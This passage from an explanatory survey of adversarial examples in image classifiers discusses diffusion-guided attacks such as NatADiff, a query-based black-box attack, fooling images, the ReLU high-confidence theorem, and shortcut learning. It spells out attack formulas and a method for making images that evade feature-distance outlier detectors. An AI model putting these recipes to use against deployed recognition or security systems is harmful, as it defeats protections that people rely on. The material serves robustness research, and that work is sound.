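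One sign of this is that pictures generated with and without the guidance look almost the same. A stronger sign comes from a defence that disrupts finely tuned noise by averaging the classifier's confidences over cropped, rotated and greyscale copies of a picture. It cut PGD's success against ResNet-50 from 99.4% to 14.5%, and the success of AdvDiff's kind of guidance with random target classes from 99.6% to 35.2%.

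An attack like this provides little evidence of how a classifier handles new or unusual scenes. A researcher who reported only the 99.6% figure could easily mistake a known weakness for a new one.

### Steering towards two classes at once

Collins and colleagues noticed that when classifiers mislabel ordinary photographs, the pictures often contain visible features of the wrongly predicted class. ResNet-50, for example, labelled a school bus beside snowbanks a snowplough. In response, they developed NatADiff, an attack that tries to add visible features of the target class to the picture.

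The attack uses Stable Diffusion 1.5, a diffusion model that draws pictures from written prompts. Suppose the true class is "burger" and the target is "banana". At each step, the model predicts the noise in the current image x three times: without a prompt, with the prompt "burger", and with the prompt "banana and burger". Call these predictions ε(x), ε(x | true) and ε(x | both), and define

v_true = ε(x | true) − ε(x)

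v_both = ε(x | both) − ε(x)

NatADiff moves the image in the direction

−(1/β) [ε(x) + (1 − μ)ω·v_true + μρ·v_both] + s·∇ log p(target | x)

where β depends on how noisy the image is at that step. The minus sign is there because the model subtracts the noise it predicts. Each term has its own job:

- ε(x) moves the image towards natural pictures in general.
- (1 − μ)ω·v_true moves it towards burgers.
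- μρ·v_both moves it towards pictures that fit the prompt "banana and burger".
- s·∇ log p(target | x) moves it towards pictures that the classifier labels "banana".

The researchers set μ to 0.2, which gives the burger prompt four times the weight of the combined prompt if ω and ρ are equal. When μ is 0, the formula reduces to the kind of guidance AdvDiff uses.

NatADiff is also designed to avoid the hidden perturbation. Before computing the gradient, it estimates the finished picture, makes several transformed copies, and averages the classifier's logits over them. Noise that works only for one exact arrangement of pixels mostly cancels out. To repair damage to the picture, the attack repeatedly adds some noise back and removes it. If the finished picture doesn't fool the classifier, the attack starts again with a larger s. Each picture takes about 103 seconds, versus 0.3 for PGD.

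In the targeted version of the attack, the target class is random. In the "untargeted" version, it is the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one, according to a language model. Any wrong label counts as a success in both versions.

### How well the attacks transfer

The researchers made pictures using the gradients of an ordinary ResNet-50 and tested them on nine classifiers, including ResNet-50 itself. The table shows how often each classifier mislabeled them.

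| Attack | ResNet-50 (source) | Adversarially trained ResNet | ViT-H, a large transformer | Average of all nine | Average without the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (real photos) | 5.3% | 3.0% | 10.9% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 4.9% | 10.5% | 17.6% | 7.3% |
| AdvDiff's guidance, random target | 99.6% | 31.4% | 25.8% | 39.0% | 31.4% |
| NatADiff, random target | 96.9% | 55.3% | 36.8% | 56.8% | 51.8% |
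| NatADiff, untargeted | 99.3% | 65.3% | 45.3% | 68.2% | 64.3% |

Collins and colleagues report the average over all nine classifiers, including the one the attack was built to fool. That classifier raises PGD's average the most. Without it, PGD's average is 7.3%, barely above the 5.7% error rate on untouched photos, while untargeted NatADiff's average falls only from 68.2% to 64.3%.

The comparison is still not quite fair, because PGD starts from real photographs and NatADiff starts from noise. The classifiers may mislabel many of Stable Diffusion's pictures without any attack, and the results for AdvDiff's guidance suggest that they do. With random targets, pictures made with this guidance fooled the other classifiers between 31% and 34% of the time on average for each of three source models. The transformations that removed most of the guidance's advantage against ResNet-50 hardly changed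 its success against the other classifiers. If classifiers already mislabel about 30% of unguided pictures, the attack itself accounts for perhaps half of NatADiff's 64.3%, which would still be far better transfer than PGD achieved.

The two-class prompt also contributed less than its role in the design suggests. With random targets, raising μ from 0 to 0.2 increased the average over all nine classifiers only from 52.1% to 56.8%. Raising μ to 0.5 increased it to 69.5%, but more pictures then contained the target object itself.

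The researchers also compared the pictures with ImageNet-A, a collection of photos that a classifier got wrong. The random-target version's pictures were more similar to these natural errors than pictures made with AdvDiff's guidance (FID 77.3 versus 92.4). The untargeted version, which transferred best, scored 95.9, and its pictures were no more similar to ImageNet-A than ordinary photos are.

### Two approaches from 2026

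An attacker who can query the real system doesn't need to rely on transfer. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, start from a real photo and use the confidences that the victim returns. Their attack works on the diffusion model's compressed version of the image, called a latent:

1. Run the diffusion process backwards to add the noise that its last five steps would normally remove.
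2. Make small random changes to the latent, turn each result into a picture, and ask the victim to classify it.
3. Estimate from the answers which direction raises the victim's confidence in a wrong label, and move the latent that way by a limited amount.
4. Remove one step's worth of noise and repeat from step 2.

The most effective version estimates the direction as

ĝ = Σₖ [S(x + ηuₖ) − S(x)] uₖ / (qη)

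where x is now the latent, each uₖ is one of q random directions, η is a small step, and S is the logarithm of the victim's confidence in the likeliest wrong label. Directions that raise S count in favour, and directions that lower it count against.

Eleven classifiers labelled 89.4% of the original photos correctly on average. The new attack lowered this to 12.1% with at most 720 queries per image, while the best transfer attack lowered it to 17.7% and NatADiff to 34.3%. With 360 queries, the new attack lowered accuracy only to 21.3%, so its lead over the best transfer attack depends on the number of queries. Its images had an FID of 59.6, close to the original photos' 57.8, while the best transfer attack's had 72.0. Four adversarially trained classifiers did no better against the new attack, averaging 9.6% accuracy.

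Chen and colleagues also added a prompt for the most likely wrong class. The strongest setting lowered average accuracy to 6.1%, but it raised the FID to 67.4 and could make features of the other class appear in the image. A weaker version of the prompt had very little effect without the changes to the latent, leaving ResNet-50 with 85.2% accuracy.

Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, use the idea of the data manifold to improve norm-bounded attacks. They argue that ordinary attacks drift away from the manifold into regions where classifiers disagree with one another, so an error in the source model often doesn't carry over. Their method passes the image through an "anchoring" operation P before each gradient calculation:

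δₖ₊₁ = Π(δₖ + α · sign(∇L(P(x + δₖ), y)))

Here δ is the perturbation, and Π keeps it within 0.03 per pixel. The method also starts from a perturbation chosen to work on randomly varied copies of the source model.

Across 16 combinations of existing attacks and 12 classifiers other than the source model, the method raised the average success rate from 22.5% to 39.3%. For plain PGD, the success rate rose from 15.2% to 28.6%, and the anchoring and the better starting point contributed about equally.

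However, the default anchoring operation just resizes the image. That smooths out fine noise, which may be enough to explain the better transfer without reference to a manifold. Using a diffusion model as the anchor added another four to five percentage points in some cases but took much more computation. Anchoring also changes only the source model's input during the search. The final image is the original plus δ, so the method doesn't ensure that the result looks more like a natural photo than PGD's does.

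### Does a picture of two things have one true label?

A picture made with the prompt "banana and burger" may contain both. If it does, the label "banana" is not clearly a mistake, and whether the attack succeeded depends on which object counts as the correct label.

As Collins and colleagues raised μ, some pictures began to show both objects, and in others the target completely replaced the true class. They chose μ = 0.2 because they found neither problem in the pictures they inspected at that setting.

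They then showed 22 people 60 pictures each and asked whether each picture contained the true class, the target class or neither. People chose the true class in 91% of cases, the target class in 7% and neither in 2%. If the same proportions hold for all the pictures, up to nine percentage points of the success rate could come from pictures that no longer show the true class.

The study doesn't settle the question of two labels, because the researchers report no "both" answer. Someone who saw a burger with a banana beside it would probably have answered "burger", and the picture would have counted as valid. The study also covered only 148 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, chosen because they are easy to recognise. The untargeted attack often aims at a closely related class, such as a similar breed of dog, and an untrained person may be unable to tell which label is right.

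### Do people notice the changes?

Fazlija and colleagues instead asked people whether a picture looked modified. They tested six attacks that start from a real photograph. Three change its colours and three use diffusion models. They ran the attacks on 2,966 ImageNet photos, each showing one clear object, to try to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50.

Of 599 people invited, 346 passed tests of colour vision, comprehension and attention. Each rated 50 real photos and 50 images from a single attack on a scale from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"), giving 34,600 ratings in total. Participants saw a random selection rather than matched pairs, so they usually could not compare an altered image with its original.

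The researchers used an equivalence test because a standard test for a difference between two averages could not show that the images look alike. It might find no difference only because the study was too small. An equivalence test starts from the assumption that the averages differ by more than a tolerance, here 0.2 points. An attack passes only if the data rule out both that the real photos score more than 0.2 points higher and that the altered images do.

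| Attack | What it changes | Altered images | Real photos | Gap | Classifier fooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Hue and saturation of the whole image | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 | 14.2% |
| cAdv | Colours, using a colourisation model | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 | 30.8% |
| Natural Color Fool | Colours of separate regions | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 | 92.2% |
| DiffAttack | A diffusion model's latent | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 | 45.2% |
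| AdvPP | Fine edges and background shapes | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 | 8.1% |
| ACA | Most of the image, redrawn from its latent | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 | 42.8% |

All six attacks failed, and even the smallest gap was more than five times the tolerance. AdvPP did best, partly because its images made people doubt the real photos too, but it rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool fooled the classifier most often, but its images were the easiest for people to spot. SemanticAdv, the oldest and simplest attack, had a smaller gap than three of the five newer ones.

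Two features of the study probably made the attacks easier to spot than they would be in practice. The classifier was hard to fool, so the attacks had to make larger changes than an ordinary network would require. Participants were also looking for signs of editing, unlike someone scrolling through photos. The results are strong evidence against claims that these images are indistinguishable from real ones, but they don't show how often a casual viewer would notice the changes.

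Automatic measures were a poor substitute for human judgement. A measure closely related to FID gave Natural Color Fool the best score of the six and AdvPP the worst, the reverse of the human ranking. Sample size may explain some of this, since such distances tend to be higher for small sets, and AdvPP produced only about 240 successful images, compared with more than 2,700 for Natural Color Fool. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model that can rate images, recognised 96% of the real photos as real but flagged only 29% of AdvPP's images as modified. The low FID in the 2026 query attack is therefore weak evidence that people would accept its pictures as real.

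### A clear label and an unmodified look

Fazlija and colleagues did not ask participants to name the object in each picture. A photo of a lizard with garish red colouring may be obviously edited, and so fail their test of imperceptibility, but still clearly show a lizard. Its true label would then still be "lizard". A sharp, natural-looking picture of an animal halfway between two breeds might instead convince everyone that it is real, even though they cannot agree on a label.

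People can give an image its intended label and still recognize it as fake. Crowd workers gave more than 86% of the GAN digits the intended label, but they could also pick out the fake in more than three-quarters of the pairs. Of these two results, only the first affects whether the digits are adversarial examples under Song and colleagues' definition, which does not require an image to pass as real in a side-by-side comparison. Whether an attacker also needs the image to look unmodified depends on who will see it, as in the examples from Gilmer and colleagues.

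## Why do classifiers confidently label inputs that no person would recognise?

An attacker doesn't need a recognisable picture if nobody will look at the input. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, searched for pictures that a classifier would label with near certainty. They didn't start from a photo or require the pictures to be recognisable, and they called the results "fooling images".

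### Evolving a picture from noise

Their main tool was an evolutionary algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the ones that raise a score. Here the score was the classifier's confidence. The algorithm stored the best picture found so far for each class and repeated these steps:

1. Pick one of the stored pictures and change it at random.
2. Run the classifier on the new picture.
3. If its confidence in any class beats the stored picture for that class, replace the stored picture.

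The algorithm represented pictures in two ways. In the first, it changed pixel values directly, starting from random noise, and the results looked like static. In the second, a small formula computed each pixel's colour from its position, which produced stripes, symmetry and repeated shapes. Visitors to a website had already used the second method to breed recognisable pictures, so the algorithm could in principle have produced them too.

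| Classifier | Type of picture | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (10 digits) | Static | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (10 digits) | Patterns | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (1,000 kinds of photo) | Static | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (1,000 kinds of photo) | Patterns | 5,000 | 88.11% |

AlexNet's median confidence on photos that it labels correctly is 86.7%, according to the *Supplementary Material for Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2015). Its confidence on the patterns was therefore about as high as on real photos.

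The low median confidence for static probably reflects the weakness of random search more than AlexNet's resistance to such images. Random search still reached 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 classes, and when Nguyen and colleagues followed the gradient instead, they reached 99.99% with pictures that were mostly unrecognisable.

Many of the patterns contained a few features of the target class, such as orange on blue for a starfish. The next section explains why a few features can be enough for a confident label. Some patterns also transferred to other networks. A second copy of AlexNet, trained from different random starting parameters, gave the patterns the same label 64.4% of the time, on average. Between AlexNet and GoogLeNet, which have different designs, the rate was about 17% to 21%. Random guessing among 1,000 labels would give a rate of 0.1%.

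### Can a label be wrong if nothing is right?

In this section, a picture's true label is what people see in it, so most fooling images have no true label. The definitions covered earlier differ on whether such inputs count as adversarial examples.

A system's purpose can determine whether a confident label for an unrecognisable input is a mistake. Nguyen and colleagues imagined an attacker who presents white noise to a security system in place of a face, a fingerprint or a voice. If the system accepts the noise, it has made a mistake, because the noise is not an authorised person. For that system, the noise is an adversarial example in the broad sense.

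Each of AlexNet's 1,000 labels names something that is not in the picture, and it has no label for "none". This does not explain its high confidence, because it could have given every label a confidence of 0.1%.

### A classifier that weighs animals

Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by weight alone, and its training data contains only animals between 3 and 30 kg. For an animal that weighs w kg, it computes two logits:

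- cat: 3
- dog: 0.5 × max(0, w − 4)

The function max(0, t), called a ReLU, is a common building block of neural networks. The classifier gives sensible answers at 5 kg and 16 kg. At 5 kg, the logits for "cat" and "dog" are 3 and 0.5, and softmax gives "cat" a confidence of 92%. At 16 kg, the logits are 3 and 6, and "dog" gets 95%.

An elephant that weighs 5,000 kg gets a dog logit of 2,498, so the classifier labels it a dog with 100% confidence, to more than a thousand decimal places. Three things combine to cause this. The training data had no examples above 30 kg, so training never penalised the classifier's answers there. Softmax has to divide all the confidence between cat and dog. The dog logit also keeps rising linearly with weight beyond the training data, so the classifier becomes more confident as inputs get further from that data.

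Nguyen and colleagues proposed a similar explanation for their images. A classifier learns boundaries between classes that divide the whole input space, including the parts without data. The region it assigns to "starfish" can be far larger than the part that contains photos of starfish, and the classifier can label a point deep inside that region with high confidence. They also suggested lowering the confidence for inputs to which a generative model assigns low probability, but this has the problems with density estimates described earlier.

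### The theorem about ReLU networks

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that the elephant problem is general. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, and in each region its logits are linear:

f(x) = Vx + a

V has one row for each class. If V has no two identical rows in any region, then for almost every input x and every ε > 0, there is a scaling factor α > 0 and a class k such that the network's confidence in k at αx is at least 1 − ε.

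The proof follows the input αx as α grows:

1. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one can never return to it. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line eventually enters one that it never leaves.
2. In that last region, the logit of class j is α(vⱼ · x) + aⱼ, where vⱼ is its row of V. This is a straight line in α with slope vⱼ · x.
3. Unless two classes tie for the steepest slope, one logit pulls away from all the others, and the gaps grow without limit.
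4. The confidence in that class is 1/(1 + Σ e^(−gap)), where the sum runs over the other classes. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks to 0 and the confidence approaches 1.

In the weight example, the last region is everything above 4 kg, where the "dog" logit rises by 0.5 per kilogram and the "cat" logit stays constant. Below 4 kg both logits are constant, so the rows are identical and the assumption fails. If a faulty scale reported negative weights, the confidence in "cat" would stay at 95% however far the reading fell.

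Adjusting the confidences afterwards does not solve the problem. Developers often divide all logits by a constant to lower a network's confidence, but the gaps between the logits still grow without limit, so a larger α restores the high confidence. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs fails for the same reason.

### Why the theorem does not cover images

The theorem guarantees high confidence only when the input is scaled by a large enough α. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, so an input scaled that far may no longer be a valid image.

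Hein and colleagues therefore tested this in practice by scaling up random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos of animals and vehicles, was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 8.1, which takes most values far above the allowed maximum of 1. When they cut the values back to the allowed range, the network was still more than 95% confident in 99.9% of cases. Scaling by 8.1 and then cutting would set about 88% of the values to exactly 1, so these inputs were probably close to plain white.

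Even without scaling, the network's average confidence was 82.5% on smoothed noise within the normal range. When a gradient attack could change each value of the noise by up to 0.3, the average rose to 100%. These results show the same lack of control over regions without training data, although the theorem does not explain them.

The researchers then added noise to the training set and trained the network to spread its confidence on that noise evenly over all ten classes. This reduced its average confidence on new noise to 10%, the lowest possible value, but an attack on the noise still raised it to 98.5%. When they trained the network on attacked noise, its average confidence after an attack was only 11.2%, and its error rate on ordinary photos did not increase.

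However, the improved network was less confident on only some real photos of unfamiliar things. Its average confidence on house numbers fell from 80.0% to 26.3%, but it stayed at 76.4% on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with different classes. Scaling up noise without limit still produced 99.9% confidence, at a median factor of 45.3, as the theorem implies.

### Adding a "none of these" class

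A more direct remedy is to give the classifier an extra label, to which softmax can assign high probability when no other label fits. Nguyen and colleagues added a class for fooling images, trained a new network with it, and then evolved new patterns to fool that network.

Retraining on fooling images hardly helped for handwritten digits. The researchers repeated the process until they had 15 networks, and by then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The last network still labelled the patterns evolved against it with a median confidence of 99.15%.

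The results for photos were better. After the researchers put 9,000 fooling images in the new class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. But the retrained network also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from the breeding website into the new class. It had apparently learned what the pattern generator's pictures look like rather than how to tell when a picture shows nothing recognisable. The test used only patterns, so it doesn't show whether images made by a gradient search would still have fooled the retrained network.

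The theorem also explains why an ordinary "none" class may not catch inputs far from the data. Its logit is linear there too, and isn't guaranteed to have the steepest slope. Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, solved this by computing the extra logit from the squares of the values in the network's last hidden layer, with positive weights. Squares eventually outgrow any linear function, so they could prove that almost every input is classified as "none" if it is scaled up far enough.

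The cat-and-dog classifier could use a third logit of 0.01 × max(0, w − 4)² − 5 for "neither". The elephant then gets about 249,600 for "neither" and 2,498 for "dog", which corrects the mistake. But "neither" only overtakes "dog" at about 62.5 kg, so the classifier still labels a 50 kg calf "dog" with 99.9% confidence and labels an 80 kg mastiff "neither". The proof covers only inputs that are far enough away, and Rashid and colleagues rely on extra training data for closer ones. Image values are bounded, so the guarantee may take effect only at distances that no image can reach.

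The theorem does not cover some newer networks. These use layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network to a standard size, so scaling up the input cannot make the logits grow without limit. Confidence therefore cannot get arbitrarily close to 100%, but a gap of 10 between two logits is enough for 99.995%.

### How much of image space is a "cat"?

If the region that a network labels "cat" extends far beyond photos of cats, how large is it? Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, tried to measure it. For a class c, they define the region as

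{x in [0, 1]^D : p(c | x) > 0.9}

where p(c | x) is the network's confidence and D is the number of values in an image. To sample the region, they start from random noise, follow the gradient that raises the confidence in c, and cut any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest limit. They stop once the confidence passes 90%.

They then estimate the effective dimension of the samples with the participation ratio:

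(λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²)

Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. The ratio is 10 if the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, and D if they vary equally in all directions.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% accuracy, the result was about 3,060 out of 3,072. For real photos of a single class, it was about 10. A second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for the photos.

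Salvatore and colleagues argue that this gap causes adversarial examples. In their view, a region with almost as many dimensions as the whole space comes close to every point, so any photo is near a "cat". They illustrate this with a simplified model in which the region is an ellipsoid with d dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to its surface is about

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

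where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 have an average squared difference of 1/6, so each missing direction adds 1/6. With D = 3,072, the first term is about 509 for d = 20 and only 2 for d = 3,060. As distances, these are 22.6 and 1.4. A standard attack that changes each value by up to 8/255 can move an image by at most 1.74, so it could cover the smaller distance if the second term were close to zero.

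If the idea is right, robust networks should have regions with fewer dimensions. This held across 18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The estimated number of dimensions fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network, which a standard set of attacks always defeated, to about 250 for the most robust ones. For one network that withstood the attacks on 71% of test images, a few samples looked like a horse, a dog and a deer. The classes with these samples had estimates between 80 and 140.

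### What does the estimate of 3,060 measure?

A neural network's confidence changes continuously, so an image with 95% confidence stays above 90% under any small enough change. The region of images above 90% confidence therefore contains a tiny ball that extends in all 3,072 directions. Strictly speaking, the region is 3,072-dimensional for every such network, including the robust ones, so the formula is wrong to model it as an ellipsoid with no thickness in the missing directions.

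The set of images that people recognise as cats also has full dimension, because a cat photo with noise too faint to see still shows a cat. The figure of 10 describes a collection of photographs, not every image a person would accept as a cat. The comparison is therefore uneven, because the researchers searched for unusual images that the network would accept but not for unusual images that people would accept.

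The participation ratio avoids the strict definition by measuring how the samples spread out, but then it matters how the researchers chose them. Their starting noise varies equally in all directions, so its own ratio is almost the maximum. With a million samples, the number they used, chance correlations reduce it slightly:

3,072 / (1 + 3,072/1,000,000) ≈ 3,063

This is almost exactly the estimate for the ordinary network. For larger images, with 150,528 values, the same calculation gives about 130,800 for pure noise, and the estimate for an ordinary ResNet-50 was just over 130,000. These networks became confident after the search had moved the noise only a short way, so the samples remained close to noise and the estimate largely reflects the search's starting point.

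An experiment with CLIP, the model trained on captioned images, fits this reading. The estimate was as high for a string of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

Salvatore and colleagues do not discuss the objection about full dimension. They repeated the search from real photos, but only to measure distance, which was slightly shorter than when they started from noise. They do not report how the starting point affects the dimension.

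The results for robust networks are harder to dismiss, because an estimated dimension of 250 shows that the search changed the noise a great deal. But a search that has to move further from its starting noise also removes more of that noise, so the method itself links distance to estimated dimension. This makes their correlation weaker evidence for the theory than it appears.

In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used a method that depends less on the spread of the starting points. They started from a training image of another class and let the search move only along a few randomly chosen directions. They added directions until it could reach 50% confidence in the target class. In a D-dimensional input space, a random flat slice with d dimensions typically meets a flat surface only if their dimensions add up to at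 least D. They therefore took the region's effective dimension to be D − d, where d is the number of directions needed. For every class in CIFAR-10, fewer than 72 directions were enough, which gives a dimension above 3,000. They found that the choice of starting images made no difference.

This is better evidence that confident regions can be reached from almost anywhere, but it doesn't show that they are large, because even a small region looks wide from close by. Salvatore and colleagues' claim of "exponentially many" confident inputs is about volume, which neither study measured directly. Dimension is a poor guide to volume, since a cube with sides of 0.5 has all 3,072 dimensions of the image space but fills only one part in 2^3072 of it.

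The two studies' findings on robustness also differ. Fort and colleagues found regions of higher dimension in networks that coped better with corrupted images, while Salvatore and colleagues found lower dimensions in networks that resisted attacks. The findings may both be right, because the studies examined different kinds of robustness and used different measurements, but they do not support a simple rule that fewer dimensions make a network more robust.

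### Altering a photo until only the classifier recognises it

A fooling image can also start from a real photo. The attacker changes the photo until people can no longer tell what it shows, while the classifier keeps its original, correct answer. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, describe this as the reverse of a norm-bounded attack. The altered input x′ must satisfy

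d(x, x′) ≥ δ and h(x′) = c(x)

where δ is large. Instead of raising the loss for the true label, their attack takes repeated steps that lower it, until the picture has changed enough.

Nie and colleagues tested their attack on 1,000 photos with the network Inception-v3. With their best method, which changed pixel values by up to 80 on a scale from 0 to 255, the network still gave about 91% of the photos their original label. Three other networks recognised fewer than 5% of the altered photos, so these images were specific to the network used in the attack. Nie and colleagues did not test whether people could recognise them.

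In a small test in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026), five people named the objects in altered CIFAR-10 images or answered "cannot tell". The table compares their answers with those of a second network that the attack had not used. "Noise" means random noise with the same L₂ size as the attack's change.

| Size of change (L₂) | Attacked network | People, attack | People, noise | Second network, attack | Second network, noise |
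|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 85% | 85% | 93% | 93% |
| 2.5 | 100% | 88% | 81% | 96.5% | 54% |
| 5 | 100% | 63% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| 8 | 100% | 37% | 44% | 64% | 15% |
| 16 | 100% | 8% | 5% | 48.5% | 14.5% |

The figures for people are rough, and the 8% in the last row is one correct answer out of 12, but the drop is too large to be due to chance. People did about as badly with random noise, so the size of the change alone may explain why they failed.

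Borji uses the second network as a stand-in for human recognition, and the table suggests that it is a poor one. At the largest change, it recognised almost half of the attacked images, compared with 8% for people. The attack seems to preserve information that classifiers can use and people cannot. (A later section on sound covers model metamers, a related kind of input that reproduces a model's internal response to an original.)

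Whether these images are adversarial examples depends on their true label. If each image keeps the label of the original photo, the network is always right, and Borji's measure of the gap between confidence and accuracy is close to zero. If the true label is instead what people see in the altered image, the most heavily altered images usually have none, yet the network still classifies them with certainty.

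Borji also tested whether outlier detectors flag such images, with each detector set to flag 5% of ordinary photos. Two detectors that rely on the network's outputs flagged none of the altered images, because the network was at least as confident as usual. A third measured how far the network's internal features were from those of the training images, and it flagged all of them. But when the attack was also designed to keep this distance small, the third detector flagged none. The attack still succeeded every time, and the changes to the images were just as large.

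Adversarial training against ordinary attacks did not help either. One network withstood a standard gradient attack on 45% of images, but the reverse attack still worked on all of them. This training teaches a network to keep its answer when a photo changes slightly, but not to drop that answer when the object has disappeared.

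## Why can features of the target class be enough to fool a classifier?

Many of the patterns that AlexNet labelled with near certainty contained only a few features of the target class, such as orange on blue for a starfish. A few features can be enough because a classifier adds up the evidence for each label and returns the label with the highest total, without requiring every part of the object to be present. It therefore labels an orange-on-blue pattern a starfish if nothing in the picture counts more strongly for another label.

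An input can carry evidence for the target class in three ways:

- through visible cues, which are things that usually accompany the class, such as open water around a shark;
- through hidden patterns, which predict the class but which people cannot see;
- through interference, in which evidence for unrelated classes changes the target's score because of how the network stores it.

In this section, the true label of a photo is the object people see in it. For synthetic data, a formula gives the true label.

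### Visible cues

Suppose a training set has 100 photos of sharks, 95 of them in open water, and 900 photos of other things, 15 of them in open water. A classifier that labels a photo "shark" whenever it shows open water is correct on 980 of the 1,000 photos without having to recognise a shark. Testing it on photos from the same source would not reveal the problem, but an attacker could get a dog labelled "shark" by photographing it in open water.

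Robert Geirhos and colleagues reviewed failures like this in 2020 under the name "shortcut learning". *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the extreme case, in which a classifier learns the cue instead of the object. Their example is a pneumonia detector that did badly at new hospitals because it had learned to recognise which hospital an image came from. In a milder case, the classifier learns both the object and the cue, and either can trigger the label.

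Researchers detect a shortcut by separating the cue from what it normally accompanies. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) applies this test to robots that follow written instructions. During training, each task comes with its own irrelevant visual cue. The researchers then swap the cues and count how often the robot attempts the task that matches the cue instead of the one in the instruction.

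Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, ran a similar test on photographs. They sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dog, vehicle and fish, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photos, either of the same class or of a random class. Both versions contain pasted objects, so traces of the editing cannot explain a difference in accuracy. Accuracy was 13 to 22 percentage points lower with random backgrounds for networks trained on the nine classes, and 6 to 14 points lower for networks trained on all of ImageNet.

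The effect was much larger when the researchers chose the background to cause an error. An attacker who could try many backgrounds for each object and keep the best one could make the classifier return the background's class for 87.5% of the objects. A single insect background made a ResNet-50 network classify 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. With random backgrounds, the networks still labelled between 54% and 78% of the objects correctly.

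Networks trained only on backgrounds, with the objects removed, were right about 40% to 50% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. But this shows what a network can learn from backgrounds when it has nothing else to learn from. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet photos scored only 12% to 21% on backgrounds alone. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why these networks relied on backgrounds less than networks trained on nine classes did.

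Training a network on objects with random backgrounds reduced its reliance on backgrounds. It raised the network's accuracy on such images by 17.3 points and cut its accuracy on backgrounds alone to 15%. It also lowered accuracy on the original photos, where the background is useful evidence. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) suggests that a network may rely less on a cue if it learns about shapes before the cue starts to predict the label.

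Neuhaus and colleagues looked for cues that decide the label when the object is missing. For each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they split the logit into components that correspond to different groups of training photos. They altered a plain grey image to raise one component as far as possible. For each class, a person inspected the ten components whose images made the network most confident, along with the training photos that raised each component most. The person marked a component as a cue if the image showed mainly something other than the object, the photos consistently showed that same thing, and the network was not responding mainly to the object. After a second person checked the results, 322 cues in 233 classes remained.

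One of these cues was the bird feeder. A feeder was fully visible in about 15% of the training photos labelled "hummingbird" and partly visible in another 15%. Four networks labelled photos of feeders without birds as "hummingbird". They also labelled graffiti as "freight car" and eucalyptus plants as "koala". A feeder has no correct label among the 1,000 classes, so whether a photo of one without a bird is an adversarial example depends on the definition. But the networks also labelled photos of bees on a feeder as "hummingbird", which is wrong because "bee" is one of the classes.

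The researchers collected 75 photos for each of 100 cues. They then measured how often a network assigned the class higher confidence in a real photo of it than in a photo that showed only the cue. A network that did not rely on the cues would score close to 1. A large network called ConvNeXt-L scored 0.80, or 0.91 when first trained on a larger collection in which some of the cues, such as bird feeders, have their own labels. These photos had already fooled at least two of four networks, so the scores do not measure how often a random photo of a bird feeder would be misclassified.

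### Patterns that people cannot see

Some useful evidence is too faint for people to notice. Suppose the 3,072 colour values in a small photo average 0.502 for cats and 0.498 for dogs, and each value varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. People couldn't see this difference in brightness, but a classifier that labels a photo "cat" whenever its average is above 0.5 would be right 87% of the time. If an attacker lowered every value in the cat photos by 0.005, the classifier would label only 5% of them correctly.

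Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that real datasets contain many patterns like this. Their definitions cover two classes, with labels y = 1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that turns an input into a number, scaled to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. It is

- ρ-useful if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, where ρ is above 0;
- γ-robustly useful if E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, where δ is any change that the attacker may make;
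- useful but non-robust if it is ρ-useful for some ρ clearly above 0, but not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0.

E stands for the average over the data distribution. In the brightness example, the scaled feature has a usefulness of 0.74, but the worst change of 0.005 per value lowers the average to −1.11. The feature is useful but non-robust, because the attacker can make it point to the wrong label.

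Ordinary training selects features only by how well they predict the label, so it doesn't favor the shape of an ear over a faint difference in brightness. On this view, adversarial noise works because it replaces real evidence for one class with real evidence for another.

### Training on nothing but attacked images

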